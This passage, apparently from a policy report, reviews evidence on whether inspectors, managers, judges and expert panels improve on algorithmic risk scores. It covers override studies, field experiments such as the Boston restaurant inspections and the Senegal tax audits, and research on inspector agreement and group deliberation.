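Prison and probation services often let staff change the risk level that a standard assessment gives an offender. Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012) studied this "professional override" in Ontario and found that the changed risk levels predicted reoffending less well than the original ones. Staff were especially willing to raise the risk level of sex offenders, perhaps because failing to predict a new offence by one of them would have seemed much worse than an ordinary mistake.

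Unknown outcomes are less of a problem here than with bail, because researchers can follow offenders living in the community whatever their risk level. But a higher level can bring closer supervision, and if that prevents a new offence, a correct decision to raise the level will look like a mistake. A regulator could misread its own records in the same way if an early inspection led a care home to improve before its next rating.

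### Hiring against a test's advice

Recruitment managers also tended to make worse decisions when they departed from a score. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that used an online test to help fill low-skilled jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, from most to least promising, but managers could still hire anyone. The data covered about 400,000 applicants, 91,000 hires and 445 managers after testing began.

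The researchers judged a hire mainly by how long the worker stayed, because these firms spent weeks training people who often left within a few months. People hired after the test was introduced stayed about 25 per cent longer, once the researchers allowed for differences between workplaces and periods.

Managers made an exception when they hired a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a yellow or green one. On average, they made 22 per cent of the possible exceptions. Managers with an exception rate one standard deviation higher (about ten percentage points) hired people who stayed 6 to 7 per cent less time. The exceptions did not seem to bring in more productive workers either, although only some of the firms had output data.

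These are comparisons between managers, so other differences between them might explain part of the result. The data also did not include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned the job down would wrongly appear to have ignored the test. The result held when the researchers looked only at cases with enough green applicants to fill every vacancy, which makes it less likely that refused offers explain the result.

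Nobody can know how long a rejected applicant would have stayed, but some applicants whom a manager passed over got a job at the same place a month or more later. The researchers compared them with the people hired ahead of them. Greens who had been passed over stayed about 4 per cent longer than the yellows hired first, though this difference could easily be due to chance. The result was clearer when managers hired reds first. The greens and yellows they had passed over stayed about 14 and 12 per cent longer than those reds. If managers had made exceptions because they knew something the test did not, the people they hired first should have stayed longer than those they passed over.

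This check would suit a regulator that eventually inspects everyone. Suppose Ofsted's senior inspectors moved some schools up the queue and others down. Once inspectors had visited both groups, Ofsted could see whether the schools moved up were worse. The delayed schools would have more time to change before their visits, but the comparison would cost almost nothing and need no extra inspections.

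The bail study identified a group of judges whose exceptions improved results, but Hoffman and colleagues did not identify such a group among managers. They warned, though, that limiting discretion could worsen the decisions of managers with useful private knowledge. They also thought a manager's judgement might be more valuable in skilled jobs with more complex tasks. Inspecting a hospital is more like those jobs than like data entry.

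### Large and small changes to sales forecasts

Supply companies have a much longer record of overrides, because they forecast demand for thousands of products. A computer usually makes the first forecast, and employees called demand planners then adjust it. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts and the actual sales from four companies. In three of the four, the planners' adjustments improved accuracy on average. This result is better than one would expect from Griffiths's objection, and it comes from forecasts that the companies relied on in running their businesses.

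Larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy more, while small ones often reduced it. A planner would normally want a definite reason for a large change, such as news that a big customer was about to leave, so large changes are more likely to reflect broken-leg cases. A small change may reflect only a planner's feeling that the forecast looks slightly wrong.

Upward adjustments were also much less likely to help than downward ones, and were more often in the wrong direction, which suggests that planners were too optimistic. For a regulator, the equivalent of optimism would be lowering a provider's risk score or raising its rating. A regulator whose panel mostly makes favourable changes, as the Teaching Excellence Framework panel did in 2017, might want stronger evidence for those than for unfavourable ones. This is only an analogy, because planners have different reasons for optimism than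 panels do.

Demand forecasts largely avoid the problem of unknown outcomes. A company learns how much of each product it sold whether or not a planner changed the forecast, so it can compare the original and revised forecasts with actual sales, although sales can understate demand if the product ran out. Regulators could make the same comparison for changes to a provider's score only if they later inspected providers regardless of the score.

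People can also improve a decision by considering something the algorithm leaves out. Fogliato and colleagues cite research by Van Donselaar and others on automatic stock orders, in which store managers considered in-store handling costs that the system ignored. An override like this can be sensible even if it makes a prediction look less accurate. Similarly, a regulator might postpone a visit because a hospital was moving wards, without disagreeing about its risk.

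### Information, feedback and incentives

Extra information helped some reviewers but not others. The hotline staff could check the caller's account and the correct family records, which seems to be why they caught so many scores that were too low. The bail judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which often lasted less than five minutes. Much of the report repeated facts the algorithm had already used. The report also included facts the algorithm had not used, such as a description of the charges and signs of mental illness, but only a minority of judges used them well. Recruitment managers could interview applicants and read their CVs, but their exceptions still turned out badly. Reviewers need both information that the model lacks and the ability to judge how much weight to give it.

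A panel member who reads a provider's file at a desk is more like a bail judge than a hotline worker. An inspector who has recently spoken to the provider's staff or patients is more like the hotline worker. A regulator may benefit more from asking people with recent knowledge of a provider than from showing senior specialists another summary of the data.

Feedback was poor in most of these jobs. A bail judge might learn that a released defendant had committed an offence, but could never learn that a jailed one would have behaved well, which could easily teach judges to be too cautious. The recruitment managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to see their mistakes directly. Hoffman and colleagues suggested giving them more information about how their hires had turned out. Demand planners could compare their forecasts with sales, but they kept making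 small changes that did harm. Feedback may be of little use unless someone sorts the results by type of change and shows them to the person who made it.

Agencies can also lose experience as staff leave. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of a child abuse hotline, found that less experienced workers followed the risk score more closely than senior ones who had done the job without it. De-Arteaga and colleagues had asked whether new staff would be as good at catching wrong scores as people who had learned to read the records before they had scores. A regulator that relies on its inspectors to catch a model's errors would therefore need to keep training them to assess providers without the score.

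Reviewers' incentives can also affect how often they follow a score, whatever its accuracy. In a study of bail judges, Albright found that recommendations for lenient bail increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. According to McKay's *Who decides?* (2025), the recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the algorithm's predictions stayed the same. One explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation gets less of the blame if the defendant commits a crime. Similarly, a reviewer at a regulator who accepted a low score for a care home could point to the model if the home later failed, but a reviewer who had lowered a high score could not.

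Public scrutiny does not necessarily improve decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct changed little, so the election seems to have made the judges more cautious but not more accurate.

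A second reviewer can also discourage overrides. In June 2017, a tool used in American immigration detention stopped recommending release. *Risk Assessment as Policy* found that officers then overrode its recommendations to detain only slightly more often, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who had decided on release. These supervisors mostly reinforced the tool's recommendations, whereas supervisors in Allegheny County helped to correct their tool's errors. Adding a senior reviewer can therefore either strengthen or weaken the score's influence on the final decision, depending on which decisions that reviewer feels safe approving.

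## Field experiments with inspectors, auditors and officials

Staff choose which scores to override, so in the records of working systems the overridden cases differ from the rest in unrecorded ways. Experiments can remove some of this difficulty. A few have involved people who choose which businesses to inspect or audit, a job close to that of a regulator's reviewers. The results conflict. In Boston, a simple formula picked dirtier restaurants than the inspectors did, while tax inspectors in Senegal clearly beat a risk score.

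### Restaurant inspections in Boston

Boston's health inspectors were supposed to visit every restaurant in their area at least twice a year, but they reached only 40 per cent. They normally chose where to go, but for eight weeks in early 2016 the city gave them lists of restaurants to visit. *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2023) uses this pilot to compare the inspectors' judgement with two formulas.

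Before each two-week period, the head inspector asked the inspectors to rank restaurants in the order they planned to visit them. Two algorithms also ranked the restaurants. One used the average number of violations at past inspections. The other was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, based on past inspections and data from the review website Yelp. City staff took restaurants from the top of all three rankings, shuffled them and asked each inspector to work down the list. The inspectors knew that staff had used data to add some restaurants, but nobody told them that an algorithm had chosen them.

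The lists contained 1,042 restaurants, far too many for the inspectors, who visited 361 and could hardly avoid choosing among them. An earlier draft of the study, *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022), gives figures for the 674 restaurants that came in the top 20 of at least one ranking. A minor fault such as standing water counts as one point, a critical violation as two, and a direct risk of food poisoning, such as poor refrigeration, as five.

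| Restaurant was in the top 20 of | Restaurants | Share inspected | Average points per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| the inspectors' ranking only | 293 | 58% | 6.8 |
| the past-violations ranking only | 97 | 29% | 11.7 |
| the ranking with Yelp data only | 108 | 27% | 11.8 |
| more than one ranking | 176 | 30% | 14.5 |

Inspectors were twice as likely to visit a restaurant that only they had chosen as one that only a formula had chosen, and nearly all of them showed this preference. They found far fewer problems at the restaurants that only they had chosen. The Yelp data made no measurable difference, but the pilot was too small to rule out a useful one.

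The table also gives a rough idea of how much the inspectors' choices lowered the number of points they found. They found about 9.2 points per visit in their 280 visits to these restaurants. They would have found about 10.3 if they had spread the visits evenly over all 674, and about 13 if they had gone only to restaurants that a formula had placed in its top 20. These estimates assume that the restaurants they skipped were as dirty as the ones they visited from the same row of the table.

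When the city asked inspectors why they had departed from the lists, they most often mentioned distance, but a restaurant from the formulas' rankings was often closer than the one they went to next. Glaeser and colleagues also checked whether the inspectors had favoured overdue inspections, serious violations or popular restaurants, and found little sign of it. The inspectors may have been following rules of thumb. People involved in the pilot said that inspectors expected trouble at chains, seafood restaurants, cheaper places and older businesses. Restaurants ranked highly only by the inspectors had been open for 7.3 years on average, compared with 3.2 and 1.7 years for those ranked highly only by one or the other formula. In the published version, Kim and colleagues accept that inspectors departed from the lists partly to pursue other objectives, but conclude that they did not do much better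 on those either.

The size of the gap is uncertain for two reasons. First, the city randomised the order of the list, but inspectors then chose whom to visit, so the selective labels problem recurred. They may have used what they knew to pick the dirtiest restaurants from the formulas' rankings. The researchers checked whether inspectors had visited the restaurants that the formulas ranked highest, and they had not. This is only mildly reassuring, because within the top 20 a restaurant's rank had almost no relationship to the violations found. Second, inspectors had ranked restaurants by when they intended to visit, which is not quite the same as predicting where they would find the most violations.

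The city might also have had good reasons not to follow the formulas. Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2019), in *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms*, the draft that names Boston, found that the formulas were more likely than the inspectors to pick restaurants serving ethnic cuisine. Some inspection departments are wary of such targeting, and the researchers stressed that inspectors who pursued aims such as fairness were not necessarily making bad decisions.

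Boston experimented for a few more years, then returned to its old system. Other cities had similar trouble. The 2022 draft reports interviews with 29 inspection departments, all of which left the final choice to inspectors. In one department that offered algorithmic recommendations, 39 per cent of the 36 inspectors had never used them. A manager in another department defended discretion by pointing to restaurants near a baseball stadium, which get busier and may let their hygiene slip once the season starts. This pattern is regular, like Oxford's tutorials, so a department could add the fixture list to its formula.

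### Tax audits in Senegal

In Senegal the inspectors did better. Until 2018 they chose every firm that the tax authority audited. The authority then let researchers use a risk score to choose about half of the firms in the audit programme, while inspectors still chose most of the rest. The audits were either full audits, in which a team visits the firm and may request information for up to a year, or desk audits, in which one inspector works through the firm's tax returns at the office.

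In *How to target enforcement at scale*, Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2022) built the score from four indicators of discrepancies, such as a firm declaring less revenue than its customs records and government contracts implied, and six of anomalies, such as a profit margin far below that of similar firms. They scored each indicator by the size of the irregularity, chose the weights by judgement, giving more to discrepancies, and added up the results over four years. They preferred this to machine learning because inspectors could understand it and because the authority had few digitised audit results to learn from. The score was therefore closer in design to the CQC's old hospital tools than to a modern schools model.

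*Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) found that audits selected by the score were 17 percentage points less likely to take place and detected 47 per cent less tax evasion than those selected by inspectors. They were also less cost-effective. The score did not reduce corruption, although making corruption harder is a common argument for taking such choices away from officials. The researchers estimated that even a machine-learning model would have increased the evasion detected only moderately. They attribute the results to the inspectors' expertise, the complexity of the task and the limits of the data.

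The direction of this result is more certain than its size. In the 2022 draft, which used incomplete records, the two methods found similar evasion relative to firms' turnover, but inspectors found larger sums because they picked larger firms. Brockmeyer (2024) reported that the two methods detected similar amounts, and that audits selected by the score were quicker and needed fewer staff. One version of the later abstract by Bachas and colleagues put the shortfall at 89 per cent, which was later changed to 47. World Bank analysts have since re-run the code in Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues (2026), *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats*, whose abstract also gives 47 per cent. The re-run confirms the calculations, but not every choice behind them.

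The early draft helps to explain what the inspectors knew. They favoured firms with high declared sales, whereas low declared sales raised a firm's risk score. A formula could easily include size, so some of the inspectors' advantage did not depend on subtle judgement. But they also seemed to do better than the score at finding evasion among firms with no information from third parties such as customs. Only about 28 per cent of taxpayers had such information, and among those firms the score was more likely to find evasion. These preliminary results fit the argument for expert review, because they suggest that people add most when the model has little data.

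The comparison was not entirely fair to the score. The inspectors doing the audits knew which cases they had chosen and which came from the "new methods". They could put more effort into their own cases, and nobody changed their pay or promotion prospects to discourage this. An inspector who expects little from a case may look less hard and find less. Conversely, inspectors may search harder at a school because a panel was worried about it.

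Inspectors have also beaten random selection. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, which doubled the rate of inspections at some factories and assigned the extra visits at random. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose. The researchers estimated that the regulator's own choices reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have. The regulator clearly knew something about its factories, but we cannot tell from this whether it would have beaten a good model.

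### Property values in Dakar

A trial with the same tax administration had the opposite result. Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, randomly divided 94 neighbourhoods of Dakar, with more than 41,600 properties, into two groups. In one, officials used their own judgement to value each property for tax. In the other, an algorithm calculated the values from satellite images and building features that officials recorded on site. The researchers also calculated the values a second algorithm would have produced from remotely collected data alone. They compared all three sets of values with certified assessors' valuations of a sample of 2,289 properties.

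Compared with officials' judgement, using the algorithm with officials' observations reduced the average error by 45 per cent. Using it without the observations reduced the error by 56 per cent, even though this version had looked weaker when the researchers were building it. Officials had entered wrong details about some buildings, and these errors outweighed any useful information they added. A regulator that asks its inspectors to rate leadership or record-keeping for use in a formula, as Dawes's research would suggest, should check that they can do it reliably.

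Differences between individual officials explained 34 per cent of the variation in the trial's valuation errors. Officials also systematically undervalued expensive properties. They did the same when they valued properties from photographs, where they had nothing to gain, so ignorance seems a better explanation than collusion with owners. They had some advantage with the cheapest fifth of properties, which the algorithm was more likely to overvalue. They also came closer to the algorithm when they had met the owner or when the property was rented. The researchers suggested that a government worried about overtaxing poor households could leave the cheapest fifth to officials and use the algorithm for the rest.

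Knebelmann and colleagues suggest that the audits turned out differently because the auditors were highly skilled and were compared with a score based on general good practice, since nobody knew in advance which firms were evading tax. The property algorithm had 4,916 professional valuations to learn from. Boston's formulas also had a long record of relevant results, and its inspectors moved to a new area every two years, which limited how well they could get to know any restaurant.

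On this reading, universities, which have had few past failures, are more like the firms in Senegal's audits, and general practices are more like the properties in Dakar. The analogy is limited because the auditors' knowledge could help only if they were good at finding evasion, and nobody has shown that a university panel is good at finding bad universities.

### A risk score for child-protection teams

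An experiment in child protection suggests that a risk score should not be judged only by its accuracy or by how often people follow it. *Better Together?*, by Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, describes a trial that randomly varied whether teams of social workers could see a risk score when deciding which reports about children to investigate. When teams had access to the score, the children were later admitted to hospital with injuries roughly 30 per cent less often.

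Teams with the score investigated no more of the children it rated as high risk than teams without it, and if anything they investigated fewer, so extra investigations of these children do not explain the result. The researchers inferred from records of the teams' discussions that having the score left people free to concentrate on other features of the report. An analyst who had only counted how often the teams agreed with the score might have concluded that they were ignoring it.

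This is the closest of these experiments to a panel, because people discussed each case together before deciding. It compared teams that had a score with teams that had none. The result is encouraging for supporters of expert review, and it is good evidence that a score can help a team, which Griffiths does not deny. For ethical reasons, no family's case was decided by the score alone, so the trial did not directly test Griffiths's claim that experts make a model's decisions worse.

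### Civil servants and human overseers

Other researchers have used invented cases, which let them control what people see. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc report three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other evidence that gave them reason to doubt it. Automation bias would have led them to follow the algorithm more readily than the expert, but this did not happen in any of the experiments. The experiments had 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, and only the largest used civil servants.

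The 904 participants were more likely to follow a prediction, whether from an algorithm or an expert, when it matched a stereotype about the group of the person it concerned. The civil servants did not do this. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal had made them more alert. If so, their alertness might fade.

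Research by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre is less encouraging about whether overseers notice a biased model. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul et al., 2024), about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals from Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one that was fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers saw a need for guidance on when to override the AI system.

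A panel that reviews cases one at a time will struggle to spot this kind of error. If a model scores small rural schools slightly too high, each score may look reasonable, and the pattern appears only when an analyst compares hundreds of them with inspection results.

### What random assignment settles

If Ofsted's senior inspectors moved some schools up the queue, Ofsted could not tell from its records whether the score's choices would have been better, because the displaced schools would be visited later or not at all. Ofsted could test this with an experiment in which a coin toss decided whose choice to follow whenever the inspectors and the score disagreed about which school to visit. The two sets of disagreements would then differ only by chance, so if one set of visits found more poor schools, the difference could be attributed to who had chosen them. Half of the schools that the inspectors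 wanted to leave alone would also be visited, which would show how often the inspectors had been wrong.

This works only if people stick to the result of the coin toss. Boston's inspectors skipped around their randomly ordered lists, and Senegal's auditors carried out fewer of the audits selected using the score. A regulator would therefore want somebody other than the reviewers to schedule the visits. It should also avoid telling the visiting inspectors how each provider was selected, so that they inspect them all equally thoroughly.

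The question an experiment answers depends on what it randomises. Grimon and Mills randomised access to a score, which tests whether the score helps people. The coin toss would randomise who has the final say, which Griffiths and the QAA disagree about. A regulator could also randomly assign some files to a panel and others to a single reviewer, to find out whether the discussion is worth the extra time.

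No trial seems to have done any of this with expert panels in hospital, school or university regulation. In most of the experiments described here, one person made each decision. The outcomes were points for dirty kitchens, money recovered from firms and the rental value of a house, which are all easier to measure than the quality of a university's teaching. An inspector's rating of a hospital trust depends much more on judgement, so a trial of such ratings would need many inspections to distinguish skill from luck.

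A trial comparing panels with scores would be hardest to run in universities. Suppose 7 per cent of universities selected by score would fail their reviews, compared with 14 per cent of those selected by a panel. By the usual formula, a regulator would need about 300 reviews of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting even this large a difference. Griffiths had 184 university reviews from seven years, and a universities regulator would probably change its standards before it had collected enough results. Ofsted and the CQC inspect enough schools and general practices to complete such a trial much sooner.

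## Studies of panels, agreement and structured review

The QAA proposed a panel of experts, which costs more than a single reviewer and should add enough to justify the expense. Combining several people's judgements cancels out some of their individual errors, and discussion lets them share facts and challenge each other's reasoning. But discussion can also make combining judgements less effective, because people who have talked are more likely to make the same mistake.

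### What averaging removes

Suppose that n reviewers each estimate the chance that a provider is poor. Their errors all have the same variance, σ², which measures how widely they scatter, and the errors of any two reviewers have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the sum of their estimates is nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

variance of the average = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

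The second term shrinks as the panel grows, but the first does not.

A panel might have five reviewers who all used to manage research universities. If each one's estimates are typically off by 10 percentage points, σ² is 100. If their errors were unrelated, the variance of their average would be 20, and the panel would typically be off by about 4.5 points. But they have had similar careers and read the same news, so their errors might have a correlation, ρ, of 0.5. The variance would then be 60, and the panel would typically be off by about 7.7 points. This is less accurate than the average of two such reviewers with unrelated errors, and adding a thousand more people with the same correlation would not make the panel more accurate than those two.

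If all five also underestimate the risk at research universities by 8 points, their average will be 8 points too low, and adding more reviewers with the same bias will not correct it. Averaging reduces noise to the extent that it is independent across reviewers, but it does not reduce a shared bias.

Goldberg's 29 psychologists fit this pattern. Averaging their ratings raised the correlation with the true diagnoses only from 0.28 to 0.35. This implies that any two psychologists' ratings correlated at roughly 0.6, so adding hundreds more psychologists would have raised the average's accuracy almost no further.

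Voting has the same weakness. If five independent reviewers are each right 70 per cent of the time, the majority will be right about 84 per cent of the time. But if a misleading file lowers each reviewer's accuracy to 40 per cent, the majority's accuracy falls to about 32 per cent, which is worse than that of any single reviewer.

### How far inspectors agree

Boyd, Addicott and colleagues (2016) provide the best figures for hospitals in *Are inspectors' assessments reliable?*. They surveyed 286 inspectors soon after the CQC's inspections of 19 hospital trusts in early 2014. Each inspector read ten short extracts from earlier inspection reports, gave each extract one of the CQC's four ratings and decided which of five areas of care, such as safety or leadership, it concerned. They measured agreement between inspectors with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means agreement no better than chance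 and 1 means perfect agreement.

For individual inspectors, alpha was about 0.79 for the ratings and 0.34 for the areas of care. The researchers then simulated groups of five who decided by majority vote, which raised the figures to 0.85 and 0.55. The simulation involved no discussion, so the improvement came purely from combining separate judgements. Varying the mix of doctors, nurses, managers and CQC staff hardly affected agreement.

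The inspectors agreed much more on some extracts than on others. For one extract, 93 per cent chose "good", while for another, 51 per cent chose "requires improvement" and 48 per cent chose "good".

Interviews suggested some reasons. One team argued about a department with three "never events" in six months. A junior doctor could not see how anybody could call it good, while senior colleagues wanted to commend what its staff had done to prevent a fourth. Some inspectors gave credit for improvement under way, although CQC policy was to rate current quality.

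For Ofsted's *Do two inspectors inspecting the same school make consistent decisions?* (2017), two inspectors visited each primary school on the same day and separately decided whether it was still good or needed a full inspection. The inspectors agreed in 22 of the 24 schools (92 per cent), with a weighted kappa of 0.795. In one of the other two, both inspectors wanted a full inspection, but one thought the school might be outstanding and the other doubted that it was still good.

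The result is encouraging, but the sample was only 24 schools, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the agreement rate is wide, from about 73 to 99 per cent. Ofsted had wanted 80 schools and arranged 54 visits, but headteachers opted out, regional offices cancelled and some schools turned out to be too large. All the schools had been rated good at their last inspection, and all the inspectors were permanent Ofsted staff.

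Keeping the paired inspectors apart was also difficult. Schools Week's *Ofsted double inspection pilot thwarted after inspectors spoke frequently* describes an earlier trial run at seven schools, in which two pairs discussed their findings and produced a single shared verdict. In the main study, Ofsted dropped one school because the lead inspector had influenced the other, and it could not rule out smaller lapses elsewhere.

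Later research found differences between groups of inspectors that this test could not have detected. Chantler-Hicks, in *Ofsted plans more ‘shadow’ inspections to test grade consistency*, reports a 2023 study in which Christian Bokhove, John Jerrim and Sam Sims analysed more than 30,000 inspections. Women who led inspections rated 5.9 per cent of primary schools "inadequate", about a third more than the 4.5 per cent for men. The gap between permanent staff and freelance inspectors was larger. After adjusting for exam results, pupils' backgrounds and previous ratings, the odds of a lower grade were about 50 per cent higher when a permanent inspector led the visit.

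Ofsted does not assign inspectors at random, so some of these gaps may reflect concerns about a school that the data did not capture. Inspectors working alone also gave fewer "inadequate" ratings to primary schools than teams of two to four did. Teams may be stricter, or Ofsted may send more inspectors to schools where it expects problems.

The difference between men and women was not clear in secondary schools. The University of Southampton (2023) suggests that the larger teams there may reduce the lead inspector's influence, as would be expected if inspectors' judgements are averaged. It also suggests that secondary inspectors may have relied more on data, or that there were too few inspections to detect a difference.

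Inspectors can also agree with one another and still be wrong. Ofsted's *The nuance of reliability studies* (2019) points out that a list of yes-or-no questions could make inspectors agree more often, but that few people would think this the best way to judge a school. Tuijn's *The quality of regulatory judgments of health care inspectors* found that Dutch inspectors judged similar institutions differently and, as a group, were too positive by their own inspectorate's standards. Adding a second inspector would have helped with the inconsistency but not with the shared tendency to be too positive.

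### Inspections as the yardstick

These disagreements matter because researchers use inspection results to decide whether a model or a panel was right. Even a small error rate can distort the test when failures are rare. Suppose that 70 out of 1,000 universities are really poor, and that inspectors misjudge 5 per cent of the poor ones and 5 per cent of the sound ones. They will fail about 113 universities, of which about 47 are sound. A perfect model would flag all 70 poor universities and no others, but it would appear to have missed 47 failures. The problem would be much smaller for hospital trusts, because most of them received poor ratings.

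Borderline cases cause trouble in every sector. When Griffiths and colleagues tested Intelligent Monitoring, they divided trusts at the line between "good" and "requires improvement". Inspectors in the survey split almost evenly across the same line over one extract. A trust's overall rating combines about 40 separate ratings, which should cancel out some of the noise, but Boyd and colleagues suspected that the CQC's method of combining them was too sensitive to changes in one or two.

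Random errors in the inspections also make a panel and a score look more alike than they are. If inspectors get 10 per cent of verdicts wrong in each direction, a panel that is really 10 percentage points more accurate than the score will appear only 8 points better. A regulator would need roughly 50 per cent more inspections to detect the difference.

### What discussion can do

Discussion in small groups can produce more accurate estimates than averaging individual answers. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2018) asked a live audience of 5,180 people general knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, then discussed some of the questions in groups of five and agreed on an answer to each. The average of four groups' answers was closer to the truth than the average of thousands of individual answers. The groups did not talk to each other, so one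 group's mistake could not spread to others. A regulator with ten reviewers might therefore do better with two separate panels of five than with one panel of ten.

General knowledge questions are an easy case for groups, since most members know something relevant. The argument for expert review depends more on facts that only one member knows, and groups handle these badly. Garold Stasser and William Titus (1985) gave groups of four students information about three imaginary candidates for student president, which taken together favoured one of them. When every member had all the facts, more than four in five groups chose that candidate. When the researchers divided the candidate's strengths among the members, fewer than a quarter of the groups did, although each group still had all the facts between its members. Members mostly discussed what they all already knew.

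A panel could easily repeat this mistake. If one of five members has heard that a care home's manager resigned last week, but all five have read the same reassuring file, they may spend most of the meeting on the file. A chair can reduce the risk by asking each member in turn for anything the others may not have seen, before anyone proposes a rating.

Discussion can also push a group further in the direction it was already leaning, which psychologists call group polarisation. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Daniel Kahneman (2000) recruited more than 3,000 people for about 500 mock juries, which considered how severely to punish companies that had injured people. Each juror gave a judgement alone before the jury discussed the case. Discussion tended to make lenient juries more lenient and severe juries more severe. A panel whose members are all slightly worried about a hospital could end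 the meeting very worried without having learned anything new.

The researchers who watched CQC inspection teams saw a different problem, in which opposing views within a team hardened. In some discussions, time ran short or a few people dominated. But inspectors also challenged each other productively, and the researchers concluded that discussion was useful if the CQC provided enough time and training.

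In the Dutch study *Experimental studies to improve the reliability and validity of regulatory judgments*, Tuijn, van den Bergh and colleagues (2014) measured the effect of discussion on inspectors' judgements. Fifteen nursing home inspectors worked together to rank written cases by risk, and could move a case only if everyone agreed. They had half an hour for four cases about pressure ulcers and another half an hour for four about staff professionalism. Afterwards each inspector rated 16 new cases alone, and the researchers compared these ratings with ratings inspectors had given before the meeting.

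| | Before the meeting | After the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of one inspector's rating, professionalism | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Reliability of one inspector's rating, pressure ulcers | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Average distance from the official standard, professionalism | 0.26 too lenient | 0.85 too strict |
| Average distance from the official standard, pressure ulcers | 0.06 too lenient | 0.37 too strict |

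After the meeting, reliability (the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the cases) improved, as did the correlation between the inspectors' ratings and the standard ratings agreed by former inspectors. But the inspectors also became too strict, by almost a whole point on a four-point scale for professionalism. They ranked the cases better and were more consistent with each other, but they would have put too many nursing homes in the high-risk categories, an error that a regulator measuring only agreement would have missed.

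The evidence that the meeting helped is weaker than a randomised trial would provide, because only 15 of the 25 inspectors attended and there was no similar group that skipped it. The study also shows that most of the benefit of averaging several reviewers' ratings comes from the first three, provided that they do not confer. By the researchers' formula, averaging three inspectors who had attended the meeting would raise the reliability of professionalism ratings from 0.59 to about 0.81, and averaging ten would raise it to about 0.93.

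### Advice on bias in fitness-to-practise panels

The Professional Standards Authority, a British regulator, oversees the bodies that regulate doctors, nurses, social workers and other health and care professionals. To decide whether somebody is fit to practise, these bodies mostly use panels of three or more people who hear evidence and then deliberate in private. In 2021 the government was proposing that one or two members of staff should settle more cases on paper, with the professional's agreement. *Cognitive biases in fitness to practise decision-making* (2021) explains that the Authority asked Leslie Cuthbert, a lawyer who had chaired such panels, which biases each method might produce.

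Cuthbert (2021), in *Advice on biases in fitness to practise decision-making*, declined to say which method was better. He thought panels suited cases with a lot of paperwork, missing information or ambiguous evidence, and cases where cultural differences mattered, as long as the panel was diverse.

Cuthbert's most useful warning for risk scores concerns two people who review a case one after the other. If the second reviewer knows and respects the first, they may simply look for evidence that the first decision was right. Cuthbert calls this a bias cascade or snowball. A senior inspector who checks a colleague's override could do the same, and the second check would then add little independent judgement.

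Cuthbert also thought that training people to recognise their biases was not enough, and that regulators should build checks into their decision-making. He wanted decision-makers to treat their first conclusion as a hypothesis and keep testing it against alternatives.

The advice is an experienced practitioner's opinion. Cuthbert states that the document is not academic research, and he did not count panels' errors or compare their decisions with later events. Much of the document lists biases that might apply. Some could make a panel member too cautious and others too relaxed, so the list cannot predict which way a panel will lean. He also notes that many of the underlying experiments involved low stakes and fixed information, unlike a hearing where a career or patients' safety may depend on the outcome. He argues that a regulator would have to follow cases over time to judge the quality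 of its decisions, for example by checking whether professionals it had cleared faced new complaints.

### Making each judgement count

Reviewers should write down their own judgements before they talk, because early discussion makes their errors more correlated. Ofsted's recent plans illustrate the problem. In *How we'll go further to ensure the consistency of our inspections*, Ofsted officials Gribbell and Braehler promised extra measures to accompany the new inspections that began in November 2025. These included more visits on which a senior inspector would join the team and help it reach "the right result". Researchers would then analyse any initial differences. Tim Leunig, an economist at the LSE, told Chantler-Hicks that junior inspectors might just follow the senior one. He proposed that both file separate verdicts and reveal them at the same time.

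A reviewer who sees the score first may also anchor on it, so the regulator could ask for a provisional view of the file before revealing the score. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this kind of delay along with other ways of making people think before they accepted an AI's advice. In their experiment with 199 people, these measures reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations of the advice did, although participants liked them less. However, a reviewer who has committed to a view may defend it against a correct score. If the model is good, a regulator could avoid this by combining the provisional view and the score with fixed weights, as the Israeli army did with its interviewers' intuition.

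The evidence for written reasons is weaker than their popularity suggests. Abebe, Brooke and colleagues (2026), in *Organisational Values, Self-Image and Inclusion*, ran an experiment with the judges of a business plan competition. As judges worked through their applications, they became less likely to recommend women, and the quality of their decisions fell. Telling them about the organisation's commitment to equal opportunity eliminated the decline, whereas making them justify their decisions to other judges had a smaller effect. A regulator should still record reasons, because it can use them to find missing variables, but it should not expect writing them to prevent mistakes. It could also give each reviewer the files in a different order, so that tired reviewers do not all judge the same providers.

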